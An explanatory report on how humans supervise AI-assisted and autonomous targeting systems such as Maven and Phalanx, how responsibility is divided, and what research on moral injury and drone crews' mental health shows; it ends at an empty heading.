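# Moral injury and diffused responsibility when humans supervise autonomous lethal systems

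## How people supervise weapons that find and select targets

For decades, armed forces have let machines do part of the work of attacking targets while a human supervisor approves the machine's choices, watches it, or stands ready to stop it. Naval guns that can fire on incoming missiles by themselves date from the 1980s. Since about 2017, armed forces have also automated some of the earlier, slower work of searching images and intelligence for targets. Supervisors risk moral injury, the term psychologists and military chaplains use for the lasting guilt, shame, anger or loss of trust that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something they believe is wrong, or are betrayed into taking part in it.

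### One strike, step by step

Suppose an army is looking for a truck-mounted rocket launcher that has shelled its troops and driven off into a wood. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US military's manual on targeting, divides the pursuit of a fleeting target like this into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. (The Pentagon approved a newer edition in April 2026 without releasing it, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, which leaves the 2018 text as the last public one.)

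Finding the truck is hard because there are so many pictures to search. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite-imaging company, said that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its pictures. The figure comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Image-recognition software can go through the pictures and mark everything shaped like a military vehicle. A person then looks at the marked shapes and decides which deserve more attention, but usually nobody looks at what the software left unmarked.

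Fixing the truck means establishing where it is and what it is. The team observes it with cameras and other sensors until they have what the manual calls positive identification. Drone software can do much of this. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that recognition that once worked at 300 metres now works at about a kilometre in combat. But recognising a type of equipment is easier than knowing what it is doing there. A drilling rig on a truck bed can look much like a launcher from above, and a real launcher may have changed hands last week. The software leaves it to a person to raise these doubts, and it is possible that no one will.

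Once the truck moves, a person or software has to keep it in view. Older tracking software locks on to a patch of pixels and loses the truck under trees. Azhnyuk, a Ukrainian developer, told the Kyiv Independent about software that still recognises its target through shadows and treelines. The human's job is mostly to decide which vehicle to follow when there are more vehicles than cameras. If people lose the truck, they have to fix its position again and may have to find it again.

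The manual's fourth step, "target", has two parts, selecting and approving. Staff select the truck by checking that it meets the commander's criteria, that the law of war and the rules of engagement permit an attack, and that it is not on any list of protected sites. They also choose a weapon and estimate the harm to anyone nearby. Software can run the list checks and rank the available aircraft. Somebody with the authority then approves the strike, which means judging, among other things, whether destroying one launcher is worth the risk to the family in the farmhouse beside the wood. American commanders insist that a human must make this judgment. Defence Industry Europe reported that Cooper, the head of US Central Command, repeated the point in March 2026 while praising how fast AI now sorts the data.

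Engaging the truck used to mean that a person guided the weapon, or at least released it. Some Ukrainian drones now switch from manual guidance to autonomous control for the final approach (Euromaidan Press, 2026). CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation makes a successful strike three to four times as likely, because jamming cuts the radio link between drone and pilot. Without that link, nobody can call the drone off if a child walks up to the truck in the last seconds. In the final step, assessment, sensors record the wreck and software can compare the scene before and after the strike. People then see whom they have killed and decide whether to strike again.

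These steps can merge. The manual allows for a system that detects, identifies and can engage a target on its own, with a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and lawyers describe a person's role with three phrases, which the US military ties to definitions in its Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives these definitions. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person monitors it and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further intervention.

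People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Lieutenant Commander Jonathan Alexander of the US Navy, in *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025), describes an operator in the loop as someone who decides what the system does at every stage, from acquiring the target to engaging it. Under the directive, a person who only picks the target for a "fire and forget" missile, which then steers itself there, is also in the loop. An analysis in Just Security points out that some weapons that can already operate with full autonomy are fielded as semi-autonomous purely because doctrine and policy require it, so a change of orders could take the person out of the loop without any change to the weapon.

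Confirmed cases of people being killed with no human in or on the loop are scarce. The strongest technical evidence involves Russia's V2U drone. Ukrainian engineers who took apart captured V2Us found no parts for communicating with an operator but enough computing power to run recognition software, and CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat. A report that surfaced in June 2026 described a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, around mid-2024, in which drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers without oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats that account as unconfirmed.

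All three phrases concern the moment of engagement. They leave out who found the truck, who decided it was a launcher, and how long anyone looked. A crew that has watched a house for two weeks is in the loop, and so is an officer who has glanced for ten seconds at a picture software put on the screen, but their jobs are very different when the question is about conscience or care.

### Three ways of dividing the work

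People still do most of the work, including finding and selecting targets, when a crew flies a remotely piloted aircraft (RPA), a drone controlled from a distance. On the MQ-9 Reaper, the standard American example, a pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission while a second crew member operates the sensors and guides the weapons. One team launches the aircraft near the war zone, and a crew in the continental United States flies the rest of the mission by satellite link, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper*. Commanders, lawyers and intelligence analysts also take part in the decision to strike, but the two crew members at the controls carry it out.

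In a more recent arrangement, a person approves targets that software has nominated. The best-documented platform for this is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme begun in 2017. An analyst quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) called it "essentially an overlay" of satellite images, drone video, and enemy and friendly positions on one map. CSIS reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying in September 2026 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user clicks on the box, compares the aircraft or missiles within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the attack, and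 watches the result on the same screen. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven can also suggest targets and help staff rank them.

Maven's most visible effect is to increase the number of targets that a few people can handle. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During the war with Iran, the US military used AI to help hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief reported in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. That averages about one target every three minutes, but many people worked in parallel, so the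 average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. People still validate the software's labels, and for targets planned in advance, such as the Iranian compound at Minab where a missile hit a school, reviewers would normally look again in the last day or two before a strike. CSIS holds that the system speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives measurements only of the speed. Albergotti reports a worry that reviewers will fall behind or, under pressure, approve targets they haven't had time to vet.

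Palantir's software can reduce the person's part further. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites company representatives who described trials in which a soldier approved a target and passed it on from a phone or tablet. They also described a case in which the software sent the target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm it by releasing the missile. An approver and a pilot in such a chain would each take a necessary step, but neither would need to have found or identified the target. David Deptula, a retired US general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them. Software that chooses which eighty pictures an officer will see in a night is hard to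 classify as either.

In other systems, a person only watches while the weapon engages by itself. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects American warships at close range, automatically searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute and assesses whether it has destroyed them, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). Because an anti-ship missile leaves no time to deliberate, the crew makes its main decision earlier, when it sets the gun to automatic. After that, the crew can hold the gun's fire if it sees a mistake soon enough. The Navy built Phalanx mainly to stop missiles, which carry no people, but the current version can also engage helicopters and small boats.

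### Causal, felt and assigned responsibility

People who argue about these systems often use "responsibility" to mean several things at once. Causal responsibility is how much a person's own choice changed the outcome. Felt responsibility is how responsible that person believes they are. Assigned responsibility is how responsible the organisation, the law or the public holds them.

A supervisor's official responsibility, causal contribution and sense of guilt can differ. In a hypothetical case, a lieutenant on a night shift receives eighty nominations from a targeting platform and approves them all. For each, she has only the image the software used. The sixty-first, a truck in a wood identified as a launcher, is a drilling rig, and three well-diggers die. An inquiry finds her name beside the approval and holds her fully responsible. Her causal contribution was small, since she followed the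 software every time and had no independent information on which to reject a nomination. She blames herself for not asking for a second image, but not for the mistake in the first, so her guilt matches neither the inquiry's finding nor her causal contribution. Another officer in the same position might feel no guilt, or might feel entirely to blame.

She could have refused that one strike, and her refusal would have saved three lives. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, instead measure the average difference a person makes over many decisions. That difference can be close to zero even when the person holds a formal veto because, they argue, the person may lack the authority to act, may be unable to see how the system reached its result, or may have full power to override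 it but seldom change what happens. The law can still hold that person fully liable. Douer and Meyer borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position, who takes the blame when the system fails much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

People's sense of responsibility can be close to their causal responsibility. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports laboratory experiments in which people distinguished signals from noise with the help of an automatic classifier, then rated how much they had contributed. Their ratings closely matched the shares that the paper's model predicted. However, the task involved no deaths and no subsequent inquiry.

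### What delegation might change

The gap between these kinds of responsibility raises the question of whether handing targeting steps to a machine lessens the supervisor's moral injury or worsens it. Alexander argues that operators may come to feel the machine's acts as their own, and disagrees with most of the few writers on the subject, who expect autonomous weapons either to spare soldiers moral injury or to numb them to what the weapons do. In *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield* (Campbell, 2026), Jesse Kirkpatrick, who studies military ethics at George Mason University, suggests that injury might come from "nominal responsibility without genuine control", but says it is still an open question whether AI increases moral injury.

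Changes in the supervisor may also affect the people targeted, by altering how carefully targets are checked. A lieutenant who feels that the machine has already decided has less reason to ask for a second image. One who expects to be blamed may look harder, or may find it easier not to look too closely. No published study appears to have measured moral injury in operators before and after their service handed targeting steps to AI. The evidence on both moral injury and target checking is therefore mostly indirect, and the closest comes from drone crews, who chose the targets themselves.

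## How an act in war becomes a moral injury

A pilot who learns that the truck he destroyed belonged to well-diggers may be troubled for a week, for the rest of his life, or hardly at all. Psychologists therefore distinguish a potentially morally injurious event, which could cause moral injury, from the injury itself. It is often unclear which of the two a study measured, and the evidence on drone crews is hard to interpret without knowing the difference.

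### Two founding definitions

In *Moral Injury*, Jonathan Shay (2014) defines moral injury by three conditions: somebody betrays "what's right", that person has legitimate authority, and the stakes are high. Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans in Boston for twenty years, based the definition on his patients' stories and Homer's *Iliad*. In the poem, Agamemnon, the commander of the Greek army, publicly seizes the captive woman whom his best fighter, Achilles, holds as a prize of honour. Achilles, who has broken none of the army's rules, then stops fighting for it.

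A group of psychologists led by Brett Litz focused on the soldier's own acts. Their paper *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (Litz, Stein and colleagues, 2009) defines moral injury as the lasting harm to mind, body, faith, conduct and relationships that comes from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. Their list of events that can cause it also includes learning about such an act, which matters for a supervisor who finds out only from an inquiry who was in the truck.

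Neither definition requires a crime. Shay retells a story he heard at a Marine Corps conference about a Marine sniper at Fallujah who saw through his scope an enemy sniper with a baby strapped to his chest. The Marine understood the rules of engagement to permit the shot, and thought he owed it to the men he was protecting. He fired and saw the bullet land. Shay offers this as an event that might cause moral injury in Litz's sense without any betrayal.

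### From the event to the injury

In Litz and colleagues' working model, the path to moral injury starts with an act that severely and abruptly contradicts what a person expects of themselves or of others. The person also has to notice the contradiction, which may take years. Training, orders and the approval of comrades and family help most soldiers accept most of what they do in war. Some feel the conflict only after they leave the forces and no longer live among people who see things the same way. A supervisor who believes that every truck on the list was a launcher sees no contradiction until somebody tells her otherwise.

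What happens next depends largely on how she explains the cause. She might think, "I approved it because I'm careless with other people's lives." That explanation is internal (the cause is her character), stable (she expects to stay that way) and global (such carelessness would show in everything she does). Or she might think, "I approved it because I had one blurred image and forty seconds that night." Litz and colleagues expect the first explanation to cause lasting shame and the second to ease the conflict, so that she can admit the wrong and keep a workable view of herself.

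A person's sense of responsibility matters at this step, though it isn't quite the same as an internal explanation. Someone can feel fully responsible for a death and still attribute it to one lapse. Litz and colleagues connect guilt with remorse over something done, and shame with a perceived flaw in the self. Guilt can be useful for a time, because it pushes people to make amends or to talk to comrades who may have a fairer account of what happened. Shame generally does more damage. Someone who feels no responsibility has little reason for guilt or shame, so if handing targeting steps to a machine changes how responsible supervisors feel, it would alter the injury at this step.

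Therapists disagree about how far to trust sufferers' own explanations of their guilt. *Cognitive therapy for moral injury in post-traumatic stress disorder* argues that people who have done harm feel guilt and shame partly because they overestimate their own responsibility and overlook the circumstances and what others did. A therapist can help them correct this. But Litz (2025), in *Moral injury*, a critical review of the field, objects that trauma therapy tends to treat self-blame as an error of judgment, when it is sometimes accurate. The lieutenant who approved all eighty nominations would be partly right to blame herself.

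Older research gives some support to the idea that guilt causes much of the harm. Litz and colleagues cite a study of Vietnam veterans in which killing, or failing to prevent it, was more strongly linked to psychiatric symptoms than a passive role was. In a 1997 study by Henning and Frueh, guilt about combat accounted for 30 per cent of the unique variance in a combined measure of intrusive memories and avoidance. Once they controlled for guilt, the amount of combat a veteran had seen no longer predicted symptoms. The sample was only 40 veterans, all with post-traumatic stress disorder, according to the review *Assessment of Moral Injury in Veterans and Active Duty Military Personnel*. A larger analysis of 1,248 Vietnam veterans found that guilt explained part of the link between atrocities and later depression. These studies can't establish whether the guilt or the symptoms came first, since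 a depressed veteran may feel guiltier looking back than he did at the time.

The last steps of the model form a loop. People who are ashamed expect rejection, so they hide what happened and withdraw from people who might have told them they were still worth knowing. Without that reassurance, they find it harder to forgive themselves and become more certain that they, and not only the act, are unforgivable. Memories of the event keep returning. Litz and colleagues think the memories are partly functional, because they remind the person of an unresolved conflict, but each return also hurts, and the person withdraws further. Some drink or take reckless risks. Others back away from success or good feelings, as if they hadn't earned them.

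In *Moral injury research at a crossroads*, Acampora, Munch-Jurisic and colleagues (2026) object that this account places too much of the injury in the individual. They propose that broken relationships may cause the injury, whereas the standard model treats them as a result of damaged beliefs. They point out that Shay's original idea concerned the bond between leader and led, and that the leading treatments already try to rebuild relationships. They are philosophers and offer a line of research more than a finished theory. Litz has moved some way towards their view. His 2025 review describes the injury as unrepaired "social pain" and the loss of trusting relationships. If they are right, whether the lieutenant and her unit still trust each other may matter as much as what she believes about herself.

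### When someone else did the wrong

Betrayal causes moral injury differently, and the betrayed person need not have done anything wrong. They attribute the event to someone else's actions and usually feel anger, bitterness and mistrust. Litz calls the lasting form "trust-violation-related" moral injury, as distinct from "shame-related" moral injury. His examples include being let down by a leader when the group's safety is at stake, and being made to cover up a grave mistake. Shay writes that people who have lost trust come to expect harm and humiliation from everyone. To stay safe, they may strike first, cut themselves off, or deceive others.

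Shay and Litz's group differ on how the body responds to moral injury. The studies that Litz and colleagues reviewed in 2009 linked atrocities to intrusive memories and avoidance, but not to the constant alarm that danger produces. Shay reports that a leader's betrayal does produce this alarm, as if the body were under physical attack. He bases this on many years of seeing patients in his clinic but gives no measurements.

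A person can suffer both kinds of injury from one event. Shay imagines a Marine who betrays a wounded friend by obeying an order to leave him behind, and who is also betrayed by the commander who gave the order. *Types of decorations, their social meaning and influence on moral injury* (2025) notes that soldiers often blame both themselves and others. Feeling less responsible may therefore not spare a supervisor from injury. A supervisor who thinks "It wasn't my fault, they gave me a false picture" has a good defence against guilt but is also accusing others of wronging him.

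### One mistaken strike, three people

Suppose a missile hits a truck-mounted drilling rig and kills three well-diggers. The lieutenant had told the pilot who fired it that the truck was a launcher. An image analyst watching the same video had noticed men unloading pipe. She typed "check?" into the chat, but nobody replied and she did not ask again. The lieutenant had approved the strike because her commander told her that a scout on the ground had seen rockets. The commander had invented the scout to get the strike done before the weather closed in.

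The pilot killed three people, and that remains true even if an inquiry clears him. He can explain what he did by the circumstances, since he fired on information he had every reason to trust. He may fully accept that this settles the question of blame and still be unable to stop thinking of himself as the man who killed them. If he tells nobody, his wife and crew have no chance to answer him, and the loop of shame and withdrawal can begin.

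The analyst witnessed the deaths and failed to prevent them. Nobody ordered her to keep quiet, so she may find it harder than the pilot to explain her part by pointing to circumstances. She might truthfully say that there were two hundred messages in the chat, and also that she was afraid of looking stupid. Her name probably appears nowhere in the inquiry's findings. Because the organisation assigns her no responsibility, nobody thinks to ask how she is or gives her a chance to make amends.

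The lieutenant asked the right question and was lied to. All three of Shay's conditions hold in her case, and she could feel no guilt but never again trust an officer she serves under. More probably, she'd also wonder why she hadn't asked to speak to the scout. The pilot was betrayed too, and learning about the lie might ease some of his guilt and leave him angry.

If the false report had come from recognition software, Shay's definition would fit less easily, because software holds no legitimate authority and can't break faith with anyone. The lieutenant would have to direct her anger at people, perhaps the officers who told her the system was reliable. *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* (VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues, 2025) defines moral injury as persistent distress from an experience that disrupts one's sense of right and wrong, or of the goodness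 of oneself, other people, institutions or higher powers. This definition doesn't require a betrayer, so even an earthquake can cause moral injury if it destroys someone's faith in a good God.

### PTSD, burnout, moral distress and remorse

Clinicians find post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) alongside moral injury more often than any other condition. Shay describes PTSD as the persistence, after the danger has passed, of habits that made sense when other people were trying to kill you. To be diagnosed, a person must keep reliving the event and avoid reminders of it. VanderWeele and colleagues point out that moral injury always concerns right and wrong, but may involve neither of these symptoms and needn't involve fear. Someone can have PTSD without any moral trouble, for example after surviving a flood, and moral injury can affect an officer who was never in danger.

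The boundary between PTSD and moral injury is less clear in practice. When American psychiatrists first defined PTSD, they counted guilt about what one had done to survive among its symptoms. Killing also predicts PTSD symptoms. Litz and colleagues cite a study in which Vietnam veterans who had killed but seen light combat had more symptoms than veterans who had seen heavy combat without killing. Litz conceded in 2025 that existing research, even taken at face value, hasn't shown moral injury to be clearly separate from general distress after a moral harm. He still thinks PTSD and moral injury are distinct, and that a person can have both.

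Burnout is exhaustion and detachment brought on by prolonged strain at work. *Moral injury in animal care workers* (2026) argues that burnout research misses the ethical side of some suffering at work, which comes from a threat to a person's values. A reviewer who checks targets twelve hours a day for months could burn out even if he believed every strike was justified. More staff and more sleep would help him more than they would help a colleague who is convinced she helped to kill a family.

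Moral distress, a term from nursing, originally meant knowing the right thing to do when the institution makes it nearly impossible. Ryu, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Moral Injury and Distress in US Military Surgeons*, interviewed 20 surgeons who had served close to the fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Rules required the surgeons to transfer local patients to local hospitals that often couldn't treat them. One surgeon described having to send a badly wounded five-year-old away in a minivan when he wanted to fly the child to a Western hospital.

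VanderWeele and colleagues widen moral distress to cover any such disruption of a person's moral understanding, and reserve "injury" for distress that persists. Litz also treats these states as a continuum, from frequent, fleeting moral frustration to rare, disabling injury. Under the British Medical Association's definition, quoted in *Moral injury in clinical and academic medicine* (2026), sustained moral distress becomes injury once it impairs a person's functioning or causes longer-term harm. On that account, months of approving targets she was slightly uneasy about might be enough to injure a supervisor, whereas under the 2009 model the violation must be abrupt and severe.

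Fitting remorse is the hardest to separate from moral injury, because a person who has wrongly killed someone ought to feel bad about it. In *Cross-disciplinary insights on moral injury conceptualization and care* (2026), experts warned that moral pain may be a sign of a working conscience. *Opening a Door to a New Life*, on forgiveness among veterans, describes guilt as constructive while it leads to amends and change, and as harmful once it becomes a condemnation of the whole self. Duration alone is a poor test, because a man can regret a death every day for forty years, write to the family, and otherwise live well. It seems better to ask whether the feeling matches what he did and whether it still lets him do anything about it. Because remorse can be fitting, an arrangement under which supervisors feel nothing after a wrongful death isn't obviously good for them, let alone for the people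 the drone might kill.

### Measuring events and measuring harm

For years researchers relied mainly on the Moral Injury Events Scale, which Nash and colleagues published in 2013 after testing it on two groups of about 500 Marines. Respondents rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), including "I acted in ways that violated my own moral code or values" and "I feel betrayed by leaders who I once trusted".

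Researchers disagree about how many things the nine statements measure. Nash's group found two factors, or clusters of answers that rise and fall together. One covers transgressions, whoever committed them, and the other covers betrayals. Bryan and colleagues later found three. *Negative Posttrauma Cognitions Mediate the Association Between Morally Injurious Events* uses their version, which has four statements on one's own transgressions, two on other people's and three on betrayal. If a study of a strike team used two factors, the pilot who fired and a bystander who only watched could get the same transgression score, and the study would lose the difference between them.

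A worse fault is that the scale mixes exposure with harm. Litz, who helped write it, explains that it pairs statements about what happened with statements about being troubled by it. Suppose two analysts watch the same strike and both strongly agree that they saw immoral acts, but one is deeply troubled and the other isn't troubled at all. On the two statements about other people's transgressions, the troubled analyst scores 6 + 6 = 12 and her colleague 6 + 1 = 7. A researcher who reads the score as exposure will conclude that they saw different things. If high scores correlate with depression, part of the correlation arises because the scale itself measures distress.

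Many studies have made the opposite mistake and reported scores on this scale as moral injury. In two nationally representative surveys of American veterans, between 10.8 and 18.8 per cent reported transgressions of their own, and between 25.5 and 41.1 per cent reported betrayal. These percentages measure how many veterans reported such events, not how many had a moral injury. The ranges are wide mainly because the two research teams used different cutoffs for counting an answer as a "yes". The reports also depend on memory, and in studies of trauma, people asked twice about the same past events often changed their answers as their symptoms rose or fell.

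The Moral Injury Outcome Scale, which an international consortium including Litz introduced in *Defining and Assessing the Syndrome of Moral Injury* (2022), measures the harm separately. Its developers held about 150 interviews with serving personnel and veterans in five countries, and also questioned clinicians. From these they drew six areas of life that moral injury can affect:

- how people see themselves and others
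- how harshly they judge
- their relationships
- their moral emotions, such as guilt and disgust
- self-sabotage
- their sense of meaning or faith

The questionnaire has 14 statements, cut from 34, and leaves out anything that overlapped with the symptoms of PTSD or depression. Respondents first say whether they have been through a morally injurious event, then rate how the worst one has affected them over the past month.

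Seven statements on the scale concern shame ("I am not the good person I thought I was") and seven concern broken trust ("I have lost faith in humanity"). Each is scored from 0 to 4, so the highest possible total is 56. In an Australian sample, a score of 37 or more was associated with impaired functioning, but *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury* (2025), a study of Swedish veterans, cautions that the threshold may differ elsewhere. Litz acknowledges that the developers didn't test whether scores predict anything beyond what can be predicted from measures of PTSD and depression.

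The separate halves of Litz's scale are useful for studying supervisors, because the lieutenant and the pilot could have equal totals for different reasons. A rival measure, the Moral Injury Distress Scale, is less suited to telling those reasons apart. By Litz's count, 16 of its 18 statements describe the aftermath of one's own acts, so an officer whose commander had lied to her might score low even if she trusted nobody. Litz is judging a competitor to his own scale, but his count is easy to check.

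### Diagnosis and treatment

Moral injury is not a psychiatric diagnosis. In September 2025 the American Psychiatric Association widened a category in its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5-TR, from "Religious or Spiritual Problem" to "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem". The category is one of the manual's Z codes, which clinicians use to record a problem that deserves attention without diagnosing a disorder. The Human Flourishing Program (2025), a Harvard group that campaigned for the change, announced it as recognition of moral injury. According to *Defining Moral Injury* (2026), the new wording covers experiences that "disrupt one's understanding of right and wrong", or one's sense that oneself, others or institutions are good. In *Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem*, Mattson, VanderWeele and colleagues (2025), some of whom proposed the change, list moral dilemmas, moral distress and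 moral injury under the category.

VanderWeele and colleagues have suggested a further category, "moral injury disorder", for distress that impairs a person's life out of proportion to what their culture or religion would expect. They say it needs much more research before anyone adopts it as a diagnosis. Others think even the Z code carries a risk. *Moral orienting systems* (2026) warns that a diagnostic frame can turn an organisation's failure into one person's problem. In the case of the invented scout, a clinician could accurately record the lieutenant's moral problem while the commander who caused it kept his post.

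Treatment is at an early stage. In 2009, Litz and colleagues outlined an eight-step therapy in which the veteran goes back over the event, discusses it with an imagined moral authority who wishes them well, and then works toward making amends and reconnecting with people. The steps target two things that keep the injury going in the model, which are that veterans explain the act by their own character and withdraw from others.

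Two randomised trials come closest to testing such methods. In 2024 Litz's team tested twelve sessions of an enhanced version of adaptive disclosure against present-centred therapy, a standard comparison treatment for PTSD, in veterans who had PTSD mostly from morally injurious events. The enhanced version added compassion training, letter-writing and deliberate practice in having good experiences with other people. In 2022 Norman and colleagues tested a mainly cognitive therapy, which ended in a plan for living by one's values, against purely supportive therapy in veterans who felt significant guilt about a trauma.

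Neither trial used moral injury as its outcome, and Litz concludes that no scientific evidence shows that any therapy works for moral injury specifically. In a trial that tracks PTSD, a veteran would count as improved if his nightmares stopped, even if he still believed he didn't deserve a good life.

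## What studies of drone crews have found

Researchers have studied the crews of armed drones since about 2010, mostly by counting how many have PTSD or another diagnosis, and have found fairly few cases. Research on moral injury came later, and the main study of it dates from August 2026. Nearly all the participants were Americans who worked with Predators and Reapers and did most of the watching themselves, so the results describe remote killing before software took over much of the searching.

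### Diagnoses in medical records

Jean Otto and Bryant Webber examined the health records of every US Air Force pilot who served between 2003 and 2011. *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes no Matter What Type of Aircraft* (Psychiatric News, 2013) reports that 709 of them flew drones and 5,256 flew manned aircraft. Otto and Webber looked for twelve outcomes, ranging from depression to family problems that needed only counselling. *Eye in the sky* (Wallace and Costello, 2017), a review of research on drone operators, reports that 8.2 per cent of the drone pilots and 6 per cent of the others had at least one of these outcomes. After statistical adjustment the two rates were equivalent, and both groups had fewer problems than the Air Force as a whole. Otto had expected the drone pilots to do worse, according to Kelly's *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots*.

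The comparison for PTSD alone depends on very few cases. Three drone pilots and twenty pilots of manned aircraft had the diagnosis, giving rates of 0.9 and 0.7 per 1,000. The margin of error on the drone pilots' rate ran from 0.3 to 2.7, so their true rate could have been less than half that of other pilots or nearly four times as high.

In 2021, Kieffer and Stahlman's *Mental Health Disorders, Behavioral Health Problems, Fatigue and Sleep Outcomes* extended the count to June 2019. It covered 2,687 drone pilots and 13,384 pilots of manned aircraft who had deployed at least once, and added 6,793 other drone crew members (sensor operators and the coordinators who pass intelligence to the crew). The table compares each group's rate of new diagnoses with the rate in all other Air Force jobs, adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and number of deployments. A value of 1 means the rates are the same.

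| New diagnoses | Drone pilots | Manned-aircraft pilots | Other drone crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental disorder or behavioural problem | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| Fatigue | 0.61 | 0.52 | 1.10 |
| Sleep disorder | 1.32 | 1.20 | 1.10 |

Both groups of pilots look healthy except for their sleep. One reason may be that pilots have to meet stricter mental and physical requirements than other recruits. But a pilot diagnosed with a mental health disorder also has to stop flying until treatment succeeds and the service grants a waiver, and often has to wait another three months to a year after that. Reporting a sleep problem is safer, and Kieffer and Stahlman suggest that some of these complaints may stand in for disorders that pilots would rather not report. If they are right, the 0.44 partly reflects how reluctant pilots are to see a psychiatrist.

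The rest of the drone crew had no such advantage, and their rate of PTSD was about a third higher than in other Air Force jobs. They include sensor operators, who guide the weapons. Many sensor operators join straight from high school, some at 17, according to *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds*. The figure doesn't show whether guiding weapons caused the higher rate, because the group also includes intelligence coordinators, who don't guide weapons, and none of its members went through pilot selection.

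### Symptoms in anonymous surveys

Anonymous surveys find more psychological problems than medical records do. For *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014) invited Predator and Reaper crews stationed in the continental United States to complete an online checklist of 17 PTSD symptoms. About half responded, 1,084 people in all, and 47 of them (4.3 per cent) reported a pattern of symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. Fewer than 1 per cent of drone pilots had the diagnosis in their medical records, while estimates for troops returning from deployment ranged from 10 to 18 per cent. Wallace and Costello note that military personnel are two to four times as likely to report symptoms in an anonymous survey as in a screening that identifies them, which would explain much of the gap between the survey and the records.

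Some crew members may not have trusted the promise of anonymity. Their commanders had urged them by email to take part, and they could answer at their workstations during duty hours. Only 27 per cent responded in Air Force Special Operations Command, against 57 per cent in Air Combat Command. If the people who had seen the worst things were the least willing to answer, the 4.3 per cent figure is too low. It could instead be too high, because people in distress may have been keener than others to answer.

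For moral injury, the choice of questionnaire is a bigger problem. None of the 17 items covers guilt, shame or betrayal, so a pilot who privately considers himself a murderer could get a low score. A sensor operator who has no regrets but whose shifts change every month might report bad sleep, irritability and poor concentration, which all count as symptoms of PTSD. About a third of the crew members outside the PTSD group had trouble sleeping, and Chappelle and colleagues think shift work may be the cause.

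Crew members who had spent more than two years at their station were 2.6 times as likely to show the PTSD pattern, and those who worked more than 50 hours a week were 2.4 times as likely. Together these two factors accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation. Longer hours also mean more time watching combat, so the result doesn't separate the effects of exhaustion from those of exposure to combat. The survey had no questions about which traumatic events respondents had been through. A quarter of them had deployed to combat before they joined the drone force, and some of their symptoms may date from then.

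A later survey, *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), was limited to 715 crew members and support staff who had seen at least one traumatic event in real time. Kieffer and Stahlman reported that over 6 per cent had the PTSD pattern. That is slightly higher than in 2014, as one would expect if exposure matters.

Reviewers have drawn different conclusions from this research. Wallace and Costello thought drone operators had about the same risk of PTSD as other personnel who see little combat. *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, a 2023 review by Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues, concluded that drone crews have more psychiatric symptoms than the crews of manned aircraft. Both reviews could be right, because symptoms are a broader category than PTSD and anonymous surveys reveal more of them than medical records do.

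It is also unclear whether crews who fire weapons fare worse than crews who only watch. In an early survey that Wallace and Costello describe, crews of unarmed surveillance drones were more exhausted and cynical than crews of armed ones. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, report more guilt, shame and brooding among strike crews. Both findings could be true if long shifts wear people down and killing makes them feel guilty. But the 2026 review is not very reliable. One of its tables lists social isolation as something that protects drone operators. The review also gives 8.2 per cent as the rate of new PTSD cases among US Army drone operators, the same figure that Otto and Webber found for all mental health problems among Air Force drone pilots. The match may be a coincidence, but the figure needs checking.

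When Wallace and Costello searched for studies of moral injury in drone operators, they found none.

### A study of moral injury itself

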